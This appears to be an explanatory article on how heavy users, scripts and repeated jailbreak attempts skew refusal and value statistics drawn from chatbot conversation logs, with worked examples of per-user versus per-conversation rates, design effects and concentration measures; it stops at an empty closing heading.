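# Heavy users, scripted traffic and jailbreak attempts in logged chatbot conversations

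## Conversation logs as evidence about a model's values

A conversation log is a stored collection of exchanges between users and a chatbot, often with the time, the model's name and some information that helps identify the user. Researchers use these logs to estimate how a language model behaves with real people, including how often it refuses requests or sets limits and which values its replies express. They usually report the results as percentages of conversations, so a user who opens fifty conversations counts fifty times as much as a user who opens one.

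Counting conversations rather than users can change the measured refusal rate a great deal. For example, a chatbot might have 51 users. Fifty of them open one conversation each and get what they ask for. The other user opens fifty, asks for the same forbidden story in each, and gets a refusal every time. Half of all conversations then contain refusals, although only one user received any.

Real logs contain heavy users, which are people or network addresses with far more conversations than most others. Some are programs that produce scripted traffic, usually many copies of one text with small changes. Others are people making jailbreak attempts, which are prompts meant to get a model to produce what it was trained to decline. How far an analyst can allow for any of them depends first on what the log records about who sent each message.

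### The public logs

WildChat is the best-known public log that includes some information about the user. Its creators put two chatbots, running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations. Anyone could use them for free, without an account, in exchange for the transcripts. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes how users had to agree twice to the collection and release of what they typed. The first release holds 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, about five per address, and covers roughly a year from April 2023. Each conversation comes with a time, a country and state, and a hashed (scrambled) IP address. The same address always gives the same hash, so an analyst can group conversations by address without learning the address itself. An address only roughly identifies a person, since one person may use several addresses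 and an office may share one.

Ai2, the research institute that hosts WildChat, warns that the site attracts developers and people connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a service that requires registration. The second bias is probably more serious for a study of values, because the things people avoid typing under their own name include much of what a model declines.

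Figures from WildChat can depend on which version of the log was used. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), which used the log to train imitation users, the ordinary public version has 837,989 conversations. WildChat's creators had removed the conversations that an automatic content classifier flagged as sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe. These make up about a fifth of the full log, and one would expect refusals to be most common among them, so a refusal rate from the smaller version doesn't estimate the same thing as one from the full log.

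The successor, WildChat-4.8M, extends the collection to 31 July 2025 and adds later OpenAI models. Its name refers to the full collection, but the public release has 3,199,860 conversations, after the removal of 1.54 million flagged ones. It again identifies users only by hashed address. After deleting duplicates, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* found that 758,979 of the remaining conversations, more than a quarter, were already in the first public file. If a pattern appears in both logs, some of the agreement comes from these shared conversations.

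The other large public log of this kind is *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which contains one million conversations from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. The conversations date from April to August 2023 and involve 25 models and 210,479 users, counted by IP address. This site also required no registration. Unlike WildChat's ordinary public file, the dataset includes unsafe conversations, which the researchers deliberately kept so that others could study them.

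LMSYS-Chat-1M has two limitations as evidence about a model's values. Each record contains a conversation number, the model's name, the text, the detected language and the output of OpenAI's moderation classifier, but nothing that links two conversations to one sender. The creators could count users, but an analyst with only the released file cannot determine whether a hundred refusals happened to a hundred people or to one. The million conversations are also divided very unevenly among the models. Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model, has 490,712 of them, GPT-4 has 7,304 and Claude-2 has 2,241. A conclusion about Claude-2's values would rest on only those 2,241 conversations, and a few heavy users could change it.

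### Company logs

The companies that run chatbots have much larger logs and can usually tell users apart by their accounts, but outsiders see only summaries. For example, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, identified by logins and browser cookies, through 812,650 conversations in 2024. Every published figure combines data from more than 200 users, and the conversations themselves stayed inside Microsoft.

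Hicke and Tomlinson then ran the same analyses on WildChat-4.8M, a public log. The tasks and subjects WildChat's users brought were most like those of Copilot's most active users. Among users active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 5.1 percent of Copilot conversations and 14.5 percent of WildChat conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use of AI. They say part of the gap may come from differences in how they processed the two logs, but they judged the gap too large to ignore.

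Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studies its own conversation log with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. A researcher writes a question, such as what task the user is working on, and Claude answers it for each conversation in a sample. The tool groups similar answers into categories and gives the researcher the number or percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each used the tool to ask their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, without seeing the conversations themselves.

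The tool drops any category with fewer than a minimum number of conversations or accounts, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). This rule protects privacy by preventing a category from describing one identifiable person. But a single account can still produce most of the conversations in a category that meets the minimum, and the published percentage would not show this.

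Because the outside groups could not read Claude conversations, they first tested their questions on WildChat. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which Anthropic attributes to WildChat's slant toward casual and creative use. The Stanford researcher Anka Reuel has a more basic complaint about company figures. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," she told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*. The pilot partly addresses this, since the partners chose their questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but it does not let anyone recount the conversations by user. Outsiders can currently get either a log of an unusual population with rough user identifiers or summaries of a more ordinary population with no identifiers.

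### How "Values in the Wild" extracts values

The usual way to identify values in a log is value extraction, in which a language model reads a conversation and names the values that the chatbot's replies show. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude in *Values in the Wild*, on a larger scale than anyone had tried before. They define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. If a user complains that a job does not match its description and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the value might be "personal agency". The definition covers only visible patterns in replies, not what goes on inside the model.

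"Values in the Wild" uses a random sample of 700,000 conversations from Claude.ai's free and Pro plans, from 18 to 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the replies in 91 percent of them. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then graded each conversation on a four-step scale from purely objective (such as a question about the capital of France) to purely subjective (such as a question about whether to change careers). The study kept only conversations graded in the two most subjective steps, which left 308,210, or 44 percent of the sample.

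Next, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each remaining conversation with instructions to look for four things:

- values of the user's that the chatbot endorsed and helped along
- values it promoted through its own choices and framing
- considerations it added that the user had not raised
- values implied by the way it redirected or reframed a request

The model extracting the values had to name each one in one to four words, or write "none". Huang and colleagues took one example from WildChat because they could not print a Claude user's words. In it, a seller asks for shorter titles for plastic food decorations, and the model extracted "helpfulness, efficiency, clarity, practical competence".

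After dropping labels that occurred in only one or a few conversations, they had 3,307 distinct values. These were the ten commonest, as shares of the subjective conversations:

| Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| helpfulness | 23.4% |
| professionalism | 22.9% |
| transparency | 17.4% |
| clarity | 16.6% |
| thoroughness | 14.3% |
| efficiency | 6.6% |
| technical excellence | 6.1% |
| authenticity | 6.0% |
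| analytical rigor | 5.5% |
| accuracy | 5.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one conversation can show several values; the average was four. Huang and colleagues also sorted the values into five broad families. The "protective" family, which covers safety, boundaries and the prevention of harm, accounts for 13.9 percent of all value mentions rather than of conversations, so that figure is not comparable with the percentages in the table.

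Reviewers checked 80 conversations and found that the extracted values matched human judgment in 98.8 percent of cases. The test was lenient because reviewers saw the model's answer and judged only whether it was acceptable. The team also did not measure how often two reviewers would agree with each other. The method found at least one value in all but 1.4 percent of conversations. For the plastic food titles, a stricter version of the prompt, which accepted only values the chatbot had stated outright, returned "none". Many of the values at the top of the table therefore reflect Claude doing the job it was asked to do. The team knew this but kept the service values because they thought the picture would be incomplete without them.

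Text that Claude writes on a user's behalf poses a further problem. If a user asks for a prayer, the extraction may record "religious devotion", and the reviewers were unsure whether such a value belonged to the model. One person who asks for prayers all week could add that label to the count many times.

Heavy users hardly affect the figure for "helpfulness", which appears in tens of thousands of conversations, but they matter more for rarer values. Three quarters of the 3,307 values each occur less than 0.04 percent of the time, which in this sample means fewer than about 125 conversations. A small group of persistent users could supply that many. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, because Huang and colleagues sampled conversations, not people. Somebody who opened one percent of the week's conversations would supply, on average, one percent of the sample. They describe no limit on how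 many conversations one account could contribute, and the frequencies they published for every value don't show how many users' conversations each value came from.

### The value axes of 2026

A list of 3,307 values is hard to compare across models, so for the July 2026 follow-up study, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, Anthropic researchers merged the values by hand into 339 broader ones. They sampled 309,815 subjective conversations, split equally among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and among the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. Claude then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in every conversation.

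The researchers used dimensionality reduction, a family of statistical techniques that finds which labels tend to appear together and replaces them with a few scales, in this case four. One scale runs from deference to caution, with values such as accommodation and respect for preferences toward one end and values such as responsible guidance and harm reduction toward the other. The other three run from warmth to rigor, from depth to brevity, and from candor to execution. Together the four scales capture 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values, so they leave out most of what distinguishes one conversation from another.

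A model's position on a scale is the average position of its conversations. Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations toward caution, and Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 toward deference. Anthropic calls such differences small compared with the variation among conversations, but consistent enough to detect.

Like the 2025 study, this one counts conversations. The researchers controlled for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values, which removes some of the distortion from heavy users. A person who keeps making one kind of risky request should shift a model's average less than they would shift a raw percentage. But a hundred near-copies of a prompt still enter the average as a hundred observations. The equal split by model and language also produces sixty groups of about 5,000 conversations, so fifty conversations from one person would make up one percent of a group, compared with less than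 0.02 percent of the whole sample. Heavy users presumably distort the results most in the languages with the fewest speakers on Claude.ai.

### Refusals and boundary-related values

Most of the argument about heavy users concerns a small part of these results, the replies in which a model refuses a request. In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot to write a fake text message from a neighbour's landlord, so that the neighbour will reveal where she keeps her spare key. The chatbot says it won't impersonate the landlord because the message could help someone get into the neighbour's home without her consent, and it offers to help write her an honest note instead.

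This reply is a refusal, meaning that the model declines all or part of a request, even though it also offers a different note. An extraction model might label it "harm prevention", "ethical boundaries", "honesty" and "helpfulness". The first three are boundary-related values here, meaning values that a model expresses when it declines or limits a request. Whether a label counts as boundary-related depends on the context, since "honesty" turns up just as easily in frank comments on a cover letter. "Healthy boundaries", which Huang and colleagues found to be typical of relationship advice, is usually not boundary-related in this sense, because it concerns the user's dealings with other people and involves no refusal.

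Refusals can also be hard to identify from their labels. Huang and colleagues had a model sort replies by how far they supported or resisted the user's values, and they put outright refusals under "strong resistance", which covered 3.0 percent of conversations. In another of their worked examples from WildChat, a user demands proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam, and the chatbot twice declines to take a side and recommends asking a scholar. This is a partial refusal by the definition above, and the instructions for "strong resistance" cover any reply that declines to answer. But the sorting model labeled it "neutral acknowledgment", and the extracted values were "epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality, deference to expertise".

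## Choosing what to count: conversations or users

After deciding which replies are refusals, an analyst has to choose whether to calculate the refusal rate as a share of messages, conversations or users. Within one log, one of these shares can be several times as large as another.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures by user and by message for three kinds of sensitive conversation. About 0.07 percent of users active in a given week and 0.01 percent of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15 percent of users and 0.03 percent of messages. For suicidal thinking, they were 0.15 percent and 0.05 percent, but the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones. The gap would probably be wider if both used the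 same definition.

All six figures can be correct. A user is counted if one of their conversations that week shows the signs, but their messages about other things, such as recipes or homework, still add to the total number of messages.

### What each unit measures

Counting messages measures the model's workload. A company that wants to know how many refusals its model writes in a day, or how much text its safety classifiers process, should count messages. But long conversations dominate the result. Suppose nine conversations have two replies each, and a tenth is a role-play with 82 replies, of which 20 are refusals. A fifth of all replies are then refusals, although nine of the ten conversations contain none.

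Counting conversations shows what someone would find by opening logged conversations at random. It is the right unit for describing a week's traffic and for adding up failures. If a model wrongly refuses thirty medical questions, the number of failures is the same whether the questions came from one nurse or thirty. The analyst needs a rule for conversations in which only some replies are refusals. A common rule is to count any conversation with at least one refusal, which gives long conversations more chances to qualify.

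To calculate the per-user rate, the analyst finds the share of each user's conversations that contain a refusal, then averages those shares so that every user counts equally. This is the better figure for someone who wants to know how often the chatbot refuses a typical user.

The per-user rate is different from the share of users who received at least one refusal, which is closer to what OpenAI reported. That share rises as the period studied gets longer, so it means little unless the period is stated. If each of a person's conversations has a 10 percent chance of a refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is 96 percent after thirty conversations.

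Hicke and Tomlinson counted by user in another way when they compared Bing Copilot and WildChat. They averaged each user's conversations within a day, then averaged that user's active days, then averaged across users. For any one user, a day with forty conversations therefore counted as much as a day with one.

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they run trials that assign whole clusters of people, such as hospitals, schools or villages, to a treatment. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example with three clusters of 10 participants each, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100 each, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 if every participant counts equally and 3 if every cluster does.

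They argue that the choice between the two should depend on the trial's purpose. If a hospital program is meant to reduce deaths, every patient should count equally. If a program is meant to stop doctors prescribing unnecessary antibiotics, an average over doctors may also be of interest, because it shows the effect on a doctor's habits. In a chatbot log, the user corresponds to the hospital or doctor, and the conversation to the patient.

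By this reasoning, the percentages in "Values in the Wild" properly describe one week's conversations on Claude.ai, but they are less suitable for showing what a typical Claude user encounters. Rates per conversation and per user both depend partly on what people ask for, so neither isolates the model's own disposition.

### How the two rates are related

A formula connects the per-conversation rate to the per-user rate. If a user has n conversations and a share p of them contain a refusal, that user has n × p conversations with refusals.

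The per-conversation rate is the total number of conversations with refusals divided by the total number of conversations. Dividing both totals by the number of users turns them into averages over users:

per-conversation rate = mean(n × p) / mean(n)

The covariance of n and p measures whether the two rise and fall together. Its definition is:

Cov(n, p) = mean(n × p) − mean(n) × mean(p)

Rearranging this for mean(n × p) and putting the result into the first formula gives:

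per-conversation rate = mean(p) + Cov(n, p) / mean(n)

Since mean(p) is the per-user rate, the last term equals the gap between the two rates. The per-conversation rate is higher than the per-user rate only if heavier users tend to have higher refusal rates, and lower only if they tend to have lower ones. There is no gap if everyone has the same number of conversations or the same refusal rate. Heavy users therefore bias a per-conversation rate only if they differ from other users in the feature the analyst is measuring.

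The formula is well known in other fields. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size*, a guide to grouped data in medicine, distinguishes "inference about all members" from inference about "a typical member of a typical cluster", which correspond to the two rates here. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, use the same formula to explain why people's friends have more friends, on average, than they do. A person with many friends appears on many people's lists of friends, just as a heavy user appears in many conversations. The average friend is also happier than the average person if popular people tend to be happier, but not if popularity and happiness are unrelated.

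Statisticians call this kind of selection size-biased sampling, in which each item's chance of being drawn is proportional to its size. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) gives the example of a surveyor who dials random residential numbers and asks how many telephone lines each home has. A home with three lines is three times as likely to get a call as a home with one, and a home with none never gets a call. The surveyor will overestimate the average number of lines per home unless they correct for this. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) lists sampling schemes among the places where size bias occurs and is unwanted.

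A random sample of conversations is a size-biased sample of users, even if it represents the conversations accurately, because users with more conversations are more likely to be included. Someone who has the chatbot's address but never starts a conversation isn't counted in either the per-conversation or the per-user rate.

An analyst can't assume that heavy users differ from light users in the same direction in every log. In Hicke and Tomlinson's figures, creative writing rose from 3.5 percent of conversations among the least active Copilot users to 6.4 percent among the most active, but in WildChat it fell from 21.6 to 14.9 percent. The WildChat figures leave out addresses with more than 161 conversations. This may matter, because fiction's share of WildChat falls when each user counts once. The heaviest addresses could raise fiction's share while moderately active ones lower it.

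The simplest check is to calculate the rate both per conversation and per user. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, a case study of a medical trial, says there is no formal test for whether cluster size is related to the outcome and recommends comparing the two averages. Modeling the relationship between size and outcome is harder, because the analyst has to guess its shape and still learns little about how much it changes the result.

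### An invented log

A hypothetical log contains 10,000 conversations from 5,000 accounts. Most accounts belong to light users, 99 belong to heavy users, and one belongs to a script that sends harmless prompts.

| Group | Accounts | Conversations per account | Total conversations | Refusal rate | Conversations with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 4,900 | 1 | 4,900 | 1% | 49 |
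| Heavy users | 99 | 30 | 2,970 | 10% | 297 |
| Script | 1 | 2,130 | 2,130 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 5,000 | 2 (mean) | 10,000 | | 346 |

The per-conversation rate is 346 out of 10,000, or 3.46 percent. The per-user rate is the average over all 5,000 accounts, with 1 percent for each of the 4,900 light users, 10 percent for each of the 99 heavy users, and zero for the script, which comes to 1.18 percent. The per-conversation rate is almost three times as high, although 98 percent of the accounts belong to light users, who rarely get refusals.

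The identity accounts for the difference:

- The mean of n × p is 346 / 5,000, or 0.0692.
- The mean of n is 2 and the mean of p is 0.01178, so their product is 0.02356.
- The covariance is 0.0692 − 0.02356, or 0.04564.
- Dividing the covariance by the mean of n gives 0.02282, or 2.28 percentage points.

Adding 2.28 to 1.18 gives 3.46, as it should.

Nearly all of the gap comes from heavy users, who add 2.45 percentage points. Light users add 0.09 points, because they have fewer conversations and a lower refusal rate than the average account. The script subtracts only 0.25 points, even though it produces more than a fifth of the conversations, because its refusal rate of zero is not far below the average account's 1.18 percent.

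A script that was refused every time would have a much larger effect. The per-conversation rate would rise to 24.76 percent, while the per-user rate would rise only from 1.18 to 1.20 percent. One account can move the per-conversation rate by more than 21 points, but the per-user rate by at most one part in 5,000.

Even a weak relationship between activity and refusals can produce a gap like this. If every account has its group's refusal rate, the correlation between n and p in this log is about 0.12. The gap is large because the number of conversations per account varies so much, with a standard deviation about 15 times the mean. In a log where everyone had between one and three conversations, the same correlation would produce hardly any gap.

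A third figure is the share of users who received at least one refusal, which is 2.96 percent (148 accounts) if each heavy user received exactly three. A company could truthfully report that 3.46 percent of conversations contained a refusal, that about 3 percent of users received one, or that the average user's refusal rate was 1.18 percent.

For light users, the per-user refusal rate is informative only as an average. A user with one conversation has a rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so the 1 percent in the table is the average of 49 people at 100 percent and 4,851 at zero. Calculating the per-user rate also requires the analyst to know which conversations came from the same user. If every conversation in the log, including the script's, arrived under its own address, the per-user and per-conversation rates would be identical.

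### How many independent conversations a log is worth

Heavy users also make an estimate less precise, even where they don't bias it. A hundred conversations from a hundred people carry more information about users in general than a hundred from one person, because one person's conversations tend to be alike. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes in individual users over time, and heavy users already differed from light users early on.

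The usual measure of this likeness is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of a feature's total variation that lies between users rather than within them. When ρ is 0, two conversations from one user are no more alike than two from different users, and when it is 1, all of a user's conversations have the same result, as with a script that sends one prompt and always gets the same answer.

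The loss of precision follows from how variances add up. Suppose every user has m conversations, and the feature has variance σ² in a single conversation. The variance of a user's total has two parts:

- m separate variances of σ²
- m(m − 1) covariances between different conversations, each equal to ρσ²

Together these come to mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], compared with mσ² if the conversations were independent. The factor in brackets is called the design effect, a term the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent conversations that would give an equally precise estimate.

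With 100 conversations from one user and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the conversations are equivalent to 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3, independent ones. Collecting more from the same user hardly helps. The first ten are already equivalent to 2.7 independent conversations, and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.33.

Confidence intervals widen in proportion to the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to language models that classify several texts by the same person, and notes that a design effect of 1.5 makes an interval about 22.5 percent wider. A design effect of 30.7 would make it about 5.5 times as wide.

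Real users don't all have the same number of conversations, so the analyst has to choose an average for m. The same work treats the plain average as a reasonable approximation. If ρ is positive, though, the plain average makes the estimate look more precise than it is, and the error can be large when a few users are very heavy. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, instead uses the size-biased mean, which is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. This is the average group size an analyst would find by drawing conversations at random and looking up who sent each one.

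In the invented log, the plain average is 2 conversations per account and the size-biased mean is 463. At ρ = 0.3, the plain average gives a design effect of 1.3, which would make the 10,000 conversations equivalent to about 7,700 independent ones. The size-biased mean gives a design effect of about 140, which makes them equivalent to about 72 independent ones.

The figure of 72 is only a rough guide because Noonan's formula assumes that group size is unrelated to the outcome and that conversations are equally alike within every group. Neither is true of this log. But the plain average is clearly far too optimistic. The script causes most of the loss. Without it, the other 7,870 conversations would count as about 1,840 independent ones. The per-user rate is much less affected because the script is only one account among 5,000.

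A log's effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. Noonan measured 1,000 rows of text, drawn as whole documents, on a single score. The rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the score's median and about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. In a study of values, a common label such as "clarity" may be spread thinly over many users while a rarer one such as "harm prevention" clusters in a few. A large effective sample size for "clarity" would then be weak evidence of a large one for "harm prevention".

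### Refusals of programming requests in WildChat

A study of programmers shows how clustering can affect a comparison of refusal rates. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025, revised 2026), O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues searched WildChat for people who expected the chatbot to do things it couldn't, such as open a web page, run code or draw a picture. They began with 11,429 English conversations containing Python code, used language models to pick out candidates, and checked each one by hand. This left 450 conversations from 338 addresses.

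Some kinds of mistaken request came repeatedly from the same addresses much more often than others. Requests to read something online came from 144 addresses, and the 26 addresses that sent them in more than one conversation accounted for 47 percent of the conversations containing them. The 62 requests for pictures and other non-text output each came from a different address. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed near-identical prompts from the same address. Of the 20 removed conversations that contained one of these mistaken requests, 18 included a request to read something online, so these requests were even more concentrated before the removal.

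A conversation counted as containing a refusal if any of the chatbot's replies used a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access". By this measure, GPT-3.5 refused in 36.0 percent of its conversations and GPT-4 in 27.2 percent. A standard test that treats every conversation as independent gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the conventional limit of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two model families refused equally often.

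But 45 of the addresses had supplied 157 of the 450 conversations. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the comparison with a mixed-effects model, which allows for some addresses tending to meet more refusals than others. The p-value rose to 0.079, and they decided not to interpret the difference further.

The estimated difference hardly changed. The two percentages imply that the odds of a refusal with GPT-4 were 0.66 times those with GPT-3.5, and the mixed-effects model gave a ratio of 0.65. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.40 to 1.05, which just includes 1, the value for no difference. The data still suggest that GPT-3.5 refuses more often, but less strongly than the first test did. They do not show that the two families refuse equally often.

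A larger difference in the same data was still significant after the adjustment. The chatbot refused in 62.9 percent of conversations that asked for pictures or other non-text output, but in only 25.3 percent of those that asked it to read something online. The p-value for differences among the kinds of request was about 0.00001 before the adjustment and 0.000002 after it. Clustering mostly casts doubt on findings that were already close to the significance threshold.

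When heavy users differ from light ones, mixed-effects models can give biased estimates of both the per-conversation and per-user averages, and a bigger sample doesn't remove the bias. Kahan and colleagues point out that such models weight each group by how much independent information it carries, so neither conversations nor users count equally. In the invented log, weighting each account by its effective sample size at ρ = 0.3 would give a refusal rate of about 1.5 percent, compared with 3.46 percent per conversation and 1.18 percent per user.

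They recommend choosing the average first and handling the clustering separately. For a per-conversation rate, the analyst takes the ordinary average and calculates its margin of error with cluster-robust standard errors, which account for similarities among each user's conversations. For a per-user rate, the analyst weights each conversation by one divided by that user's number of conversations, then takes the weighted average and calculates its margin of error the same way.

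The choice of unit matters less for some comparisons between models. If one model's refusal rate is five percentage points higher than another's for both light and heavy users, and both models serve the same mix of users, the difference is five points whether we count conversations or users. Even then, the odds ratio can change with the unit if heavy users are refused more often than light users. Random assignment can give each group in a trial a similar mix of participants, but people in a public log often choose their model, and a heavy user may send everything to one model.

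## Identifying users and measuring how concentrated the conversations are

The per-user rate and the effective sample size are only as reliable as the identifiers used to calculate them. Identifiers can split one person into several apparent users, which makes a log look less concentrated than it is, or merge several people into one, which makes it look more concentrated.

### Ways of telling users apart

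| Identifier | Splits a person who | Merges people who |
|---|---|---|
| Account | opens several accounts | share a login |
| Browser cookie | clears cookies or changes browser or device | share a browser |
| Hashed IP address | moves between networks or gets a new address from the provider | share a network, such as an office, a campus or a VPN |
| Browser headers | updates the browser or changes device | have the same browser version and language settings |
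| Similar prompts from one region | writes about unrelated things from each address | paste the same popular prompt |

Accounts are usually the most reliable way to identify users. Hicke and Tomlinson had a combination of logins and cookies for Bing Copilot users, and they considered WildChat's hashed IP addresses far less reliable.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildChat* how they joined 2.7 million recorded turns, each a user's message with its reply, into conversations. They matched turns by the earlier text, the IP address and the browser headers, which are details a browser sends with each request, such as its version and preferred languages. Some IP addresses changed in the middle of a conversation, so the team relaxed the address match where necessary. An address is even more likely to change over several months, which makes it a weak way to identify users.

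Headers rarely changed, because they usually depend on the device. They are too common to identify anyone by themselves, but the public log includes them, so an analyst can combine them with the addresses. Two addresses in one state with the same unusual headers may well belong to one person. Several people probably share an address that has many different headers.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* used a clustering algorithm to group prompts longer than 30 characters, then treated two addresses in the same state as one user if they had sent prompts in the same cluster. This reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users, a 22 percent drop. The method also links addresses indirectly. If address A matches B on one prompt and B matches C on another, all three become one user, even if none of A's prompts match C's.

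*AI Fiction in the Wild* warns that this method can merge too many addresses when people use templates. Two Californians who paste the same popular prompt for writing image descriptions would be counted as one user. This is a serious drawback for a study of refusals, because people often copy jailbreak prompts from the internet, so the method would merge many of the people the study needs to count.

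The released LMSYS-Chat-1M file has neither user identifiers nor timestamps, so similar prompts are almost the only clue to which conversations came from the same user. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat to estimate whether a refusal makes people less likely to send another message. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Kireyev calculated the margins of error by grouping near-duplicate prompts instead of grouping by user. WildChat includes IP addresses, so it can be used to check how well this substitute works.

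In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations from WildChat, a refusal appeared to make users 8.2 percentage points *more* likely to continue. The 95 percent confidence interval depended heavily on the grouping:

- With every conversation treated as independent, it ran from 6.0 to 10.3 points.
- With near-duplicate prompts grouped, it ran from 0.3 to 16.0.
- With conversations grouped by address, it ran from −5.9 to 22.2.

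Only the last interval includes zero. Grouping by prompt accounted for some of the similarity among a user's conversations but missed enough to change the conclusion. In other sets, the two groupings gave similar intervals, and in some, grouping by prompt gave a wider interval. An analyst therefore can't assume that grouping by prompt errs in a known direction.

### Conversations per user and top shares

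The simplest way to describe concentration is to compare the mean and median number of conversations per user. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied a subset of WildChat, excluding users with three or fewer conversations. The remaining 7,955 users had a median of 8 conversations, and their 139,535 conversations work out to a mean of 17.5. A mean more than twice the median indicates that a minority of users have far more conversations than the rest.

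A top share, the percentage of conversations that come from the most active 1 or 2 percent of users, is easier to interpret. In the invented log of 5,000 accounts and 10,000 conversations, the top 1 percent consists of the script and 49 heavy users, who supply 36 percent of the conversations. The top 2 percent supply 51 percent. Among WildChat's English-language fiction users, 2 percent account for more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations.

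Some published figures look like top shares but don't measure the share of the heaviest users. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025), in *Show or Tell?*, report that 2,092 long-term users out of 18,964, or 11 percent, wrote 28 percent of the requests in their subset of WildChat. Long-term users had at least ten conversations spread over more than 14 days, which excludes anyone who had 500 conversations in a single weekend. The team had also removed consecutive conversations that were very similar or very close together in time, so the heaviest 11 percent of addresses in the original log probably supplied much more than 28 percent.

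The user counts in these two papers are inconsistent too, although both start from the same 211,414 requests. In the 2026 paper, users with more than three conversations account for 139,535 of them. If users with three or fewer supplied the other 71,879, there must be at least 23,960 such users, which is more than the 2025 paper's total of 18,964 users. The team may have applied another filter or identified users differently. A concentration figure is hard to use without the rule for counting users and the filters applied beforehand.

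Concentration also looks lower in a random sample of conversations than in the full log. A user with ten conversations has less than a half percent chance of appearing more than once in a 1 percent sample, so nearly every such user who appears will look like a one-time visitor. Where possible, the analyst should measure concentration before sampling.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

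A Lorenz curve shows the whole distribution of conversations across users. The analyst ranks users from lightest to heaviest, then plots the cumulative share of users on the horizontal axis and their share of conversations on the vertical axis. If everyone had the same number of conversations, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In the invented log, the lightest 98 percent of users account for 49 percent of conversations, so the curve climbs steeply over the last 2 percent.

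The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. For n users with x₁ to xₙ conversations, sorted from fewest to most, it equals:

G = Σ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n × Σ xᵢ)

For five users with 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 conversations, the numerator is −4 − 2 + 0 + 2 + 24 = 20 and the denominator is 5 × 10 = 50, so the Gini coefficient G is 0.4. G would be 0 if every user had the same number of conversations.

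The same formula can measure other kinds of concentration. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) applies it to weekly use counts to measure how concentrated students' chatbot use is in a few weeks. A high value on this measure is not evidence that a few students account for most of the use.

The largest possible Gini coefficient also differs between datasets. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025), a study of Reddit comments, divides each community's coefficient by the maximum possible for its number of users, so that small and large communities are comparable. In a conversation log, the maximum usually depends more on the mean number of conversations per user, m, than on the number of users. Every user in the log has at least one conversation, so inequality is greatest when one user has many conversations and everyone else has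 exactly one. In a large log, the Gini coefficient is then about 1 − 1/m.

The invented log has a mean of 2, so its coefficient can't exceed 0.5. Its actual value of 0.49 looks moderate but is almost the maximum. WildChat's first release has about five conversations per address, so its maximum is near 0.8. Comparing the two logs' raw coefficients would be misleading because their maximums differ.

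Two logs can also have nearly the same Gini coefficient even though their heaviest users supply very different shares of the conversations. If 3,750 accounts have one conversation each and 1,250 have nine each, the coefficient is 0.50, but the top 1 percent of accounts supply only 3 percent of the conversations, compared with 36 percent in the invented log. The top shares and the largest user's number of conversations are more useful than the coefficient for judging a refusal rate.

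All these measures change when one user's conversations are split across several addresses. If the script in the invented log used a new address for each of its 2,130 conversations, the share of the top 1 percent would fall from 36 to 21 percent and the Gini coefficient from 0.49 to 0.28, even though the same people and script had produced the same traffic.

### Power laws and cutoffs

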